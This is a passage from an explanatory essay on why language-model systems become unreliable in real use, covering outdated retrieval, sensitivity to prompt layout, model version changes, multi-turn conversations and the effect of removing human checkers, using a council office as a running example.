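Retraining a model every time a council changes a rule isn't practical, so the main remedy is retrieval. A program turns the user's question into a search query, finds matching documents on the web or in the office's own files, and puts passages from them in the prompt. The model can then use the current text to answer. In many systems, the model itself determines when to search and what to search for.

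Dai and colleagues tested a simple version of retrieval. For each question, a keyword search picked five news articles from before the event, and the prompt included up to 512 words of each. The researchers also varied the date of the most recent article the search could return. As that date moved closer to the event, the open model Mixtral 8x7B did better on true-or-false questions and refused to answer less often. Its refusal rate was 14% to 28% without articles and 3% to 15% with them. Retrieval didn't stop the decline over the years, and Llama 3 8B could do worse with articles than without them when all the articles predated its own cutoff.

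The process can fail at several points. First, the model may not search. A question about this morning's news clearly needs a search, but "How long do I have to appeal?" looks as if it has a settled answer. A model that decides for itself whether to search has to recognise that its knowledge may be out of date, and there is reason to doubt that it can. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares how many facts GPT-5 and three other large models can answer correctly with how many they claim to know, and concludes that the models are poor judges of their own knowledge. A model that overestimates what it knows will skip searches it needs. An office can avoid this risk by having its software search every time, but this makes prompts longer and answers slower.

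If the model does search, it may find an outdated page. This is hard to prevent with a search that looks for similar wording, because the old and new versions of a rule can differ by a single number. The old version may even rank higher, since more pages link to it. *HoH* (2025) tests the effect of outdated text, using 96,124 questions and a mock search engine that holds both current and superseded documents. It reports that such text makes models "highly prone" to confident wrong answers. That can be worse than having no document, because without one the model might have expressed uncertainty.

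The model may also answer from memory even when the right page is in its prompt. The text of the page and the patterns learned in training both influence each token, and nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the answer will follow the page. Dai and colleagues' test gives a rough idea of how often this happens. When the prompt contained the original article with the answer, accuracy approached 90%, so at least one answer in ten was still wrong. Those errors also include misreadings, refusals and faulty questions, so reliance on memory can account for only part of them. However, few of the articles contradicted something the model had already learned. A new threshold does, so the model could answer from memory more often when a rule has changed.

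Telling the model always to rely on the document can fail because the document may be outdated. Llama 3 8B did worse with old articles even though its training covered later events. Choosing well between a document and what the model learned in training requires knowing how old each is, but web pages often have no date.

### A threshold that changes in April

Suppose the council reduces the tax bill of households with a weekly income below £320, and raises this limit to £345 on 1 April 2026. In May, a resident with an income of £335 asks whether she qualifies. She does. The office's model searches the web and could find any of these pages:

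| Page | Limit on the page | Likely reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The council's current page | £345 | She qualifies |
| A council leaflet from 2024, still online | £320 | She doesn't qualify |
| A charity's advice page with no date | £320 | She doesn't qualify |
| A January news report about a proposed limit | £360 | She qualifies, but the reply gives the wrong limit |

Without a search, even a model with a June 2026 cutoff could give the old limit, because its training text would contain perhaps three months of pages with the new limit and several years of pages with the old one.

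To see how the risks combine, suppose the model searches for 90% of such letters, finds the current page in 80% of those searches, and follows that page 95% of the time. If it gives a wrong limit in all other cases, the share of replies with the right limit is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 68%

These rates are invented, but multiplying them shows how three fairly good steps can produce a poor result. If the office instead puts its current page in every prompt, only the last step can fail and the share rises to 95%. Somebody then has to keep that page up to date without deleting the old figure, because a resident who asks in May about February's bill needs the £320 limit.

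Retrieval also creates a new way for wording to change an answer. "Can I get help with my bill?" and "What is the income limit for council tax reduction?" may lead to different searches and different pages. Two residents with the same income could then get opposite replies, even if the model would answer both questions consistently from the same page.

Errors of this kind barely lower average accuracy. If 30 out of 1,000 applications come from households with incomes between £320 and £345, a model that always uses the old limit decides 97% of cases correctly but wrongly refuses the reduction to all 30 of those households. A clerk who checked 100 random decisions would find about three of these errors on average, and would have roughly a 5% chance of finding none.

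## Why do models react to changes that leave the meaning alone?

If a clerk replaces a colon with a dash, the council's prompt still asks for the same thing, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens. Pretraining doesn't require it to give both versions the same answer. As *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, a language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

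P(u₁, …, u_N) = P(u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁) × … × P(u_N | u₁, …, u_N₋₁)

Pretraining raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts in its training data. It never compares two texts that mean the same thing, so it doesn't directly penalise the model for continuing them differently. Even a perfect predictor would react to form, because a message typed in capitals tends to continue differently from one in neat paragraphs.

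Very small edits can change the tokens. Many token lists store a space together with the word after it, and they treat capital and small letters as different characters. The splits and numbers in this table are invented, but they show how this works:

| Text | Tokens | Token numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department: Waste | "Department", ":", " Waste" | 512, 25, 7081 |
| Department:Waste | "Department", ":", "Waste" | 512, 25, 3390 |
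| DEPARTMENT: WASTE | "DE", "PART", "MENT", ":", " W", "ASTE" | 88, 1406, 960, 25, 371, 2217 |

A stray space at the end of a prompt can also change the output. If the prompt ends with "Department:" and a space, the usual next token, " Waste", would double the space. To avoid that, the model has to use "Waste" without the leading space, which rarely follows a lone space token in training text.

Models learn how different tokens relate to each other. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and both models spelled more than 99% of them correctly. Different tokens make different answers possible, but they don't explain when or why the answers change.

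### Layout as evidence about the document

One explanation is that a model uses the whole prompt, including its layout, to infer what kind of document it is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call the kind of document a "concept". According to Stanford AI Lab, a concept for news topics would include the typical words, the way people write news articles, and the relation between an article and its topic. For a list of separate concepts, the formula is

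p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose a resident writes, "My new bin hasn't come and you have charged me twice." The prompt could resemble a staff record, where "Department" means the one that has to act, or a public complaint form, where it means the one the writer blames. Say the probability of "Waste" is 30% in a staff record and 80% in a complaint form, and the only alternative is "Finance". If colons are four times as common in staff records and dashes four times as common in complaint forms, and the two kinds of document are otherwise equally likely, the layout determines the answer:

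| Layout | Staff record | Complaint form | Probability of "Waste" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colon | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40% |
| Dash | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70% |

Solved examples should make the layout matter less. If each example is three times as likely in a staff record, three examples multiply the odds that the text is a staff record by 27. The probability of "Waste" becomes 30% with the colon and 36% with the dash, so the model now answers "Finance" with either layout.

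This calculation counts the layout as evidence only once. If the dash counts as evidence in every example, each example multiplies the odds of a staff record by 3 × ¼ = ¾, so more examples would make the model more confident in the wrong kind of document.

Xie and colleagues prove a result with the same structure. Given enough examples, the model's most probable answer becomes the right one, provided that each example supplies more evidence about the task than the unnatural joins between examples take away. A join is unnatural when ordinary text would rarely continue that way. A biography might go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but a list of solved examples jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof also assumes that no separator is much more typical of one concept than of another, and the dash in the office's prompt violates that assumption.

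To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. The models learned new tasks from examples in the prompt, but not when the training documents came from only one concept, when those documents had random transitions between tokens, or when the task came from a concept absent from training. This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the training data and the ability disappeared. But the training data contained only about 10 million tokens of meaningless text.

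Su and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B did much better on one test when the prompt specified which character separated the examples. This also fits the theory, because naming the character removed ambiguity about the prompt's structure.

### Why order is a problem for this account

If the solved examples are interchangeable, their order carries no information about the task, so a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule should give the same answer for any order. But in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

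*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests a related requirement, the martingale property. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the next letter is about waste. Seeing that letter may raise or lower its prediction for the one after, but the average of the possible new predictions, weighted by the model's own probabilities, must still be 60%. The models met this requirement over short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones, so the paper concludes that their learning isn't Bayesian.

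In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply that such departures are a matter of degree. They measured how much worse models predict than an ideal Bayesian learner, and found that the models' predictions were closer to that learner's than to predictions made by simply counting past outcomes. They also intervened on token positions and traced the effect of order to positional encoding, which represents where each token is in the prompt.

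Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that the perplexity of a text should be the same whether a model predicts it forwards, backwards or in any other fixed order, since all of these describe one probability distribution. But when they retrained GPT-2 on scientific text in different orders, the perplexities differed. They link the differences to biases in how the models use position and nearby tokens.

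Bayesian inference therefore explains why layout matters well, but explains poorly why the order of interchangeable examples matters. Recency bias and similar effects probably come at least partly from how models process position.

### Common answers are easier than rare ones

McCoy and colleagues start from the fact that training rewards the prediction of probable text. They predict that models will do better when the task, the right answer or the input is common, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One of their tests used rot-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4's accuracy was:

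| Task | What varied | More common | Less common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode rot-13 | The right answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The right answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | The version of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode into rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

The reason for the effect of the answer is Bayes' rule, by which

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

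Suppose a model has learned a cipher imperfectly. It gives the coded message a probability of 0.6 if the source is the right sentence and 0.1 if the source is a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is ten times as common in ordinary text, it gets the higher score, 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. GPT-4 made errors like this with a less common cipher. It decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

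McCoy and colleagues argue only that rare cases are harder for models, not that models can't do rare tasks or that they compute Bayes' rule internally. To make sentences less probable, they replaced words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the result for the least probable set. The results show that changing the text changes accuracy, but they don't prove that frequency in training is the reason, because the researchers didn't vary the training data and shuffling also makes a sentence incoherent.

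These results explain which letters a model is likely to get wrong better than they explain why rewording a letter changes the model's answer. Rewording a letter doesn't change the right answer; it mainly changes how common the input is. How common the input is had the weakest of the three effects, and it had no significant effect on GPT-3.5. Rewording an instruction may matter more, because it can make a familiar task look like a rare one.

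McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in a follow-up called *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on rot-13 ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of tasks, but partly because the tasks were too easy. On a harder sorting task, where every word in the list began with "i", it was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

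The follow-up also shows that a rare task can be harder even when accuracy barely falls. When forming acronyms, o1-preview got 100% right using the first letters of words and 99.9% using the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Current models may well get all of these tasks right, so counting reasoning tokens could be a better way to look for this effect than measuring accuracy.

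### How far apart two equivalent prompts end up

A model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. If the model represented only meaning, this hidden state would be nearly the same for prompts with the same meaning.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested this on 11 small models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 equivalent templates. If Δh is the difference between two prompts' hidden states at some layer, and g measures how quickly the log probability of the next token changes with the hidden state, then approximately

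|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 70 in the last. The sensitivity ‖g‖ fell, but too little to stop the bound from rising. By contrast, an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are prompt-sensitive because their layers move equivalent prompts further apart.

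The bound is weaker evidence than it looks because it only limits how much an answer can change, and doesn't show that the answer does change. For example, if g = (1, 0) and Δh = (0, 70), the bound is 70, but the change is zero because the hidden states differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's outputs to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They can't have done this for Llama, so part of the growth may come from hidden states getting longer.

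In a more informative experiment, they copied the hidden state from one prompt into the model while it processed an equivalent prompt, then let it continue. Before this change, Qwen1.5 4B's log probabilities for the right answer differed by 2.49 on average between the two prompts, which corresponds to one probability being about 12 times the other.

| Where they copied the hidden state | Difference in log probability | Equivalent ratio of probabilities |
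| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

Some of this reduction is inevitable, because copying one prompt's hidden state into another makes the rest of the two calculations more similar. The experiment shows that changing the prompt affects the answer through differences in hidden states. It doesn't show why the states differ, or whether a model trained to keep them closer would answer as accurately.

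Typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu suggest this is because typos break words into unusual tokens, while paraphrases leave most tokens intact. That fits the results of *Brittlebench*, where word-level noise was usually more harmful than paraphrasing.

Liu and Chu also found that the template explained more of the variation in the models' raw next-token scores than the question did, except in the two smallest GPT-2 models. However, a template could explain a lot of this variation without changing any answer, for example by raising the scores for A, B, C and D equally.

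### True and false statements in unfamiliar wording

Hidden states also contain information about whether a statement is true. Haller and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. They altered the statements with typos, extra punctuation or a word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars*. If unfamiliar wording disrupts what a model has learned, the probes should do worse as perplexity rises.

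On a set of simple facts in their original wording, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time. Performance fell steadily as the wording became less familiar. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so the fall wasn't just due to testing probes on text unlike their training data. Performance also fell about as quickly on questions the model had answered correctly in their original wording, so a right answer doesn't show that the underlying information is stable.

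Larger models weren't consistently more robust. The probes' performance fell most steeply for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. But when Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models directly whether a statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust.

Unfamiliarity can't fully explain this, though. Translation harmed the separation without raising perplexity, and some high-perplexity topics, such as electrical engineering, held up better than more familiar ones, such as American history. The link between perplexity and performance is also only a correlation. A typo makes text less familiar and breaks up its tokens, so either could be responsible. A probe also reads only one hidden state, so its failure doesn't prove that the model will answer wrongly.

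### Differences that the usual corrections miss

An organisation can try to correct for distribution shift without knowing what happens inside the model. The standard method, importance weighting, gives each old case a weight equal to its type's current share of cases divided by its earlier share. In the earlier letter-sorting example, letters that raised several matters went from 5% to 40% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. Letters about one matter each get 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. Applying these weights to last year's errors correctly predicts this year's error rate of 13.2%.

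The correction fails if something the office didn't record has also changed. Suppose the 30% error rate on letters about several matters was an average of 10% for new cases and 50% for letters that follow up a phone call the text doesn't mention. Last year, half of the letters about several matters were follow-ups, but this year 90% are. Their error rate becomes 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%, and the overall rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 46% = 19.6%, not the corrected estimate of 13.2%.

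Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the missing information may be outside the text, like the phone call, or in the text but lost when a model turns it into numbers. They bound the resulting error in the corrected estimate:

|error in the estimate| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

C_Y measures how much the missing information helps predict the model's mistakes, C_D measures how much it helps distinguish new cases from old ones, and ρ measures how closely the two are related. The office can estimate σ (how well the recorded information predicts mistakes) and ν (how uneven the weights are). It can't calculate the other three without knowing what is missing, but if any of those three is zero, the missing information does no harm. For instance, a change in who writes the letters matters only if it also affects the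 errors.

Lin and colleagues tested the standard correction on GPT-4.1, using a well-known set of school mathematics problems and two altered versions. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed to solve the problems. The correction's estimates were too optimistic for both versions, especially the one with changed logic. The researchers used simpler text models to compare the original problems with the logic-changed ones. Most of these models detected hardly any difference, so the weights made almost no correction.

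This work explains why a corrected test score can still be too high, but not what happens inside the model when a different layout changes its answer.

### Does step-by-step reasoning fail outside the training distribution?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that models that write out intermediate steps are reproducing patterns of reasoning from their training data. They predict that accuracy will collapse as problems become less like those in training. A model that has instead learned the rule for each step should be able to combine the rules in new ways, so writing out the steps could in principle protect it from changes in form.

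The researchers trained models from scratch on an artificial task with two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, so BINS becomes OVAF. The other moves the first letter to the end, so BINS becomes INSB. Every problem involved applying two operations in a row, and the models had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

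The models got 100% right on combinations they had seen in training. After training on the other three combinations, they had to move the first letter to the end twice. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. They seem to have continued with a familiar combination. For BINS, that would mean writing INSB correctly, then replacing the letters to get VAFO instead of moving the I to the end to get NSBI.

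In another test, models gave right answers but wrote wrong steps. The two operations give the same result in either order, so models trained on one order always got the right answer for the other, but they always wrote the intermediate string for the order in training. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

These experiments show that a model can write convincing steps without having learned a general rule. They are weaker evidence about today's reasoning models. The models trained from scratch had at most 3 billion parameters and saw only two operations, so little in their training would have taught them that operations combine freely. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, but only after training them further on the same artificial problems. When the new combinations made up only about 0.015% of the training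 data, models still learned them quickly, which suggests they had already learned most of what they needed.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on error outside the training distribution, but it doesn't predict failure. Leaving aside a small term for sample size, it is

error in use ≤ error in training + 2 × B × Δ

where B is the largest possible error and Δ, between 0 and 1, is the distance between the two distributions. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the bound only says that the error is no larger than the largest possible error.

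The training methods also differ in an important way. Zhao and colleagues taught their models to imitate worked solutions. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* suggests that OpenAI's o1 probably relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards results, as well as text prediction. With reinforcement learning, a procedure that works on many problems can earn more reward than one that merely looks like the training examples.

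The follow-up by McCoy and colleagues supports a position between the two sides. O1-preview handled rare versions of tasks far better than earlier models had, so its reasoning wasn't confined to common patterns. But when the tasks got harder, it again did better on common versions than on rare ones. In the ReDial experiments, step-by-step reasoning also reduced GPT-4o's losses on dialect but didn't eliminate them.

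### Which explanations are causal?

The artificial training experiments give the clearest causal evidence because the researchers controlled everything the models learned from, but the experiments were small. The interventions on hidden states and positions also give causal evidence, but they show where in a model an effect arises, not why training produced it. McCoy and colleagues show that rare answers cause errors, though the link to training frequency is an inference. Haller and colleagues report only a correlation.

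These explanations probably apply to different parts of the problem. Inference about the kind of document best explains sensitivity to layout, and positional processing best explains sensitivity to order. Broken-up tokens plausibly explain why typos do so much damage. The probability of the answer helps explain which correct answers most easily become wrong.

A model might react to a change in layout because it uses layout to infer what kind of document it is reading, or simply because the new layout is unfamiliar. Researchers could test these explanations by training two models on the same texts, but with the layouts randomly reassigned for one of them. Each layout would be as common as before but would no longer indicate the kind of document. If models use layout as evidence, the model trained on reassigned layouts should be much less sensitive to layout. If rare layouts are just harder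 to process, both models should still do worse on them.

Researchers can also compare changes that raise perplexity equally, as ReDial did with typos and dialect. To test the role of hidden states, they could train a model to bring the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together and then count flips. If the distance between hidden states causes flips, this training should make them rarer without reducing accuracy.

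## Why can a system that passed its tests fail once people depend on it?

Suppose the council office runs a pilot in March. It uses one model and one prompt to sort 500 letters that residents sent through the web form, and a clerk checks every result. The model sorts 450 correctly, or 90%. In the autumn the office starts using the system for all 10,000 letters it receives each month, and the clerks stop checking.

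The office will probably describe the system as 90% accurate. But it measured that figure under conditions that no longer hold:

| In the pilot | In full use |
| --- | --- |
| One prompt, which the office tested | Each team edits the list of departments, and a software update changes the layout |
| Residents who use the web form | Everyone, including people who write on paper, in dialect or in a second language |
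| Rules and vocabulary as of March | A new income limit from April, and "iced" charging bays |
| One version of the model | Whichever version the supplier still offers |
| A clerk reads every result | Nobody does |

None of these changes requires a mistake by the office, and several can happen in the same month. The pilot was also fairly small. With 500 letters, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 1.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be between 87.4% and 92.6%. Even if nothing changed after the pilot, the office could see about 740 to 1,260 errors a month.

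### What a few points amount to

If accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, the office sends 1,200 letters a month to the wrong desk instead of 1,000. A drop of that size is well within the pilot's margin of error.

Flips can affect more people than that with no fall in accuracy at all, as with the office's two equally accurate layouts. If 10% of letters flip between two such templates, the monthly figures might be:

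| | Letters a month |
| --- | --- |
| Right with both templates | 8,500 |
| Right only with template 1 | 500 |
| Right only with template 2 | 500 |
| Wrong with both | 500 |

Both templates score 90%, so the scores gave the office no basis for choosing between them. The outcome for 1,000 residents a month depends on which one it chose.

Errors grow faster when the model has to complete several steps in a row. An agent that handles an appeal might have to find the account, look up the rule, check the dates and calculate the amount. If it has ten such steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of cases correctly. At 96% per step, it completes 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%. Losing two percentage points of accuracy per step nearly doubles the failure rate, from 18% to 34%.

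This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Neither assumption is quite true. If the same 4% of letters caused the errors at every step, 96% of cases would still succeed. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its errors at each step, the success rate per step would rise from 96% to 98%, and the overall rate from 66% to 82%. But a misread date at step two can make later steps harder, which lowers the overall rate. The 66% figure therefore shows roughly how quickly small errors add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

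### The supplier changes the model

Most offices send each letter to a model on a supplier's servers. The request names the model, but the supplier can change which model that name refers to.

The best-known study of how model behavior changes between versions, though now dated, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the level of guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out the steps, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. On another arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between the two versions.

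Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical response to the study's first version, argues that the model's behavior had changed but that there was no evidence of lost ability. The first version's primality test used only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June one called almost every number composite, so both were mostly guessing. They also objected to the programming test, which failed any answer with extra text around the code and never checked whether the code was correct.

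The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the study, with 500 primes and 500 composites. That looks like an answer to the first objection, but it is only a partial one. The critics had used composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about 67.4% of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A program that called every number prime unless the last digit ruled it out would score

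0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 67.4% = 83.7%

which is almost exactly GPT-4's score in March. GPT-4 may therefore have had very little ability to lose. For anyone whose software depended on the March version, this is not much comfort. The critics make the same point, that a change in behavior can break a product just as thoroughly as a loss of ability.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

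A customer can usually avoid this kind of surprise by asking for a dated version, but only until the supplier retires it. According to OpenAI's retirement schedule, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its date, and the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 lasts about as long. OpenAI gave six months' notice for the GPT-5 version and three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If the council spends six months on purchasing and a pilot, it might get less than a year of full use before it has to move to a model it has never tested.

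Developers' own upgrade instructions are the best current evidence of how much changes when customers switch models. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* gives its core principle as "Do not perform a blind model-string replacement", meaning that customers should not just swap one model name for the other. One reason is that GPT-5.4 usually did no reasoning unless the customer asked for it, whereas GPT-5.6 does a medium amount by default. The same request can therefore become slower and more expensive, and in some set-ups it stops working. OpenAI's *model guidance* advises even customers moving from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol to review the migration advice first.

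Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives an example of a prompt that stops working after a switch to a newer model. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, this line didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking first, except at the low effort setting. Thinking counts towards the maximum length of a reply, so if the limit is tight, the model can reach it before starting its answer.

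These documents show that behavior still changes between versions, including versions a few months apart. They don't report how many answers change, so the council can't tell from them whether its 90% will hold after an upgrade.

A single product name may cover several models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one of them, based partly on how complex the request seems. Two clerks who ask the same question in different words could therefore get answers from different models.

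### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In the pilot, each letter came with everything the model needed, but real cases often don't. A resident asks whether she can get help with her bill, mentions in her next message that her weekly income is £335, and only then adds that the bill is from February. The model might tell her after the second message that she qualifies, because the current limit is £345. The limit in February was £320, so the model then has to correct its answer.

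Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models cope when a user reveals a task over several messages. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into small pieces. For example, a mathematics problem about snowballs became five messages, and only the last mentioned that some of the snowballs melt. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. As a control, the researchers also gave models all the pieces at once in a bulleted list. They ran every instruction ten times on each of 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

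Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models in the study. Its average scores out of 100 were:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a program | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Query a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Give commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve a school mathematics problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
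| Describe a table in a sentence | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise about 20 documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, performance was 39% lower in relative terms when models received an instruction in pieces, one at a time. It was only about 5% lower when they received the pieces together as a list, so the rewording needed to split the instruction explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause problems.

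Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer a full solution too early, using assumptions to fill in missing details, and then kept relying on that solution after later messages contradicted it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

The researchers attribute most of the loss to unreliability. For each instruction, they define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability more than doubled. This split is less informative for four of the six tasks, where answers are scored only as right or wrong. On those tasks, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, the same as a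 model that succeeds in eight. A drop from 80% to 20% would change neither measure, so the fall in average performance is the safer result.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the failures to a mismatch between what users express and what models take them to mean, and notes that the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption. A real resident might say "no, I meant February". Rewriting the user's messages before the model saw them recovered much of the lost performance. Laban and colleagues think their set-up was, if anything, too easy on the models, since every simulated conversation eventually supplied all the necessary facts. Both could be right, because some users may correct the model and others may leave out facts it needs.

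*Found in Conversation* (2026) reran the test on five models, including small Llama models, and reports that further training largely closes the gap. The training teaches a model to wait to answer until it has the facts, using the answers it gives to complete instructions as the target. This suggests the problem is more a habit than a fixed limit. No one seems to have published results for the frontier models of late 2026, so nobody outside the companies knows how much of the habit remains.

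A clerk using an older model can get better results by starting a new conversation and listing all the facts there. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the user gave instructions piece by piece, 76.6 when the user also repeated everything at the end of the conversation, and 90.9 when it got the same list of facts in a new conversation.

### Why the office doesn't notice

A program that calls a function that no longer exists stops with an error message, but a model that relies on last year's deadline still produces a polite, well-organised letter. Anthropic's migration guide covers both kinds of failure. Some changes make a request fail with an error code, while others let it succeed. For example, the default amount of thinking is higher in Fable 5.2 than in Claude Opus 5.5, and this change "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results". An office that doesn't measure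 its results would notice only the change in cost.

Staff are unlikely to notice a gradual decline in accuracy by eye. A clerk who reads 50 letters would expect five errors at 90% accuracy and six at 88%, but chance alone moves that count by about two in either direction. Answers that flip when the prompt template changes are even harder to notice, because the clerk sees only the answer from the template in use.

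The office does find out about some errors. If a letter about bins lands in the tax department, somebody there will forward it. But a resident who is wrongly told that she has missed the deadline for an appeal may give up without complaining. The office's record of errors will therefore tend to leave out some of the most harmful ones.

Past success also misleads people. If a colleague applied the 14-day rule correctly on Monday, it's reasonable to expect them to apply it correctly on Tuesday to a letter that words the question differently. That inference is weaker for a model, because rewording alone can change the answer.

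### With and without a person checking

How much all this matters depends on whether the model assists a clerk or replaces one. Suppose clerks who check every result catch 80% of the errors. (This figure is invented, and real ones vary by occupation.) These are the errors that get through each month:

| | Clerk checks every result | Nobody checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model at 90% | 200 | 1,000 |
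| Model at 88% | 240 | 1,200 |

Removing the clerk causes the largest change in the table, multiplying the errors by five even though the model stays the same. This effect is easy to overlook because residents in the pilot received the combined work of the model and the clerk, so any good impression they had of the service was partly due to the clerk.

Checking is less useful when people don't have enough time for it. One clerk checking the results for 10,000 letters over 21 working days would have to approve about 476 a day, or one every 53 seconds in a seven-hour day. At that speed, the process may be automated in practice, even if the office calls it assistance.

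A clerk can also be wrong in the same cases as the model. A clerk will catch a bin complaint filed under tax, but may not know that the income limit changed last week. The 80% would then be much lower for the letters that a shift has affected. The gap between accuracy and reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measured also matters more for unsupervised agents, because a person can make up for an unpredictable model with extra work, while an automatic process passes every error on.

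### Who answers for a wrong answer?

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied after travelling, but Air Canada refused the refund.

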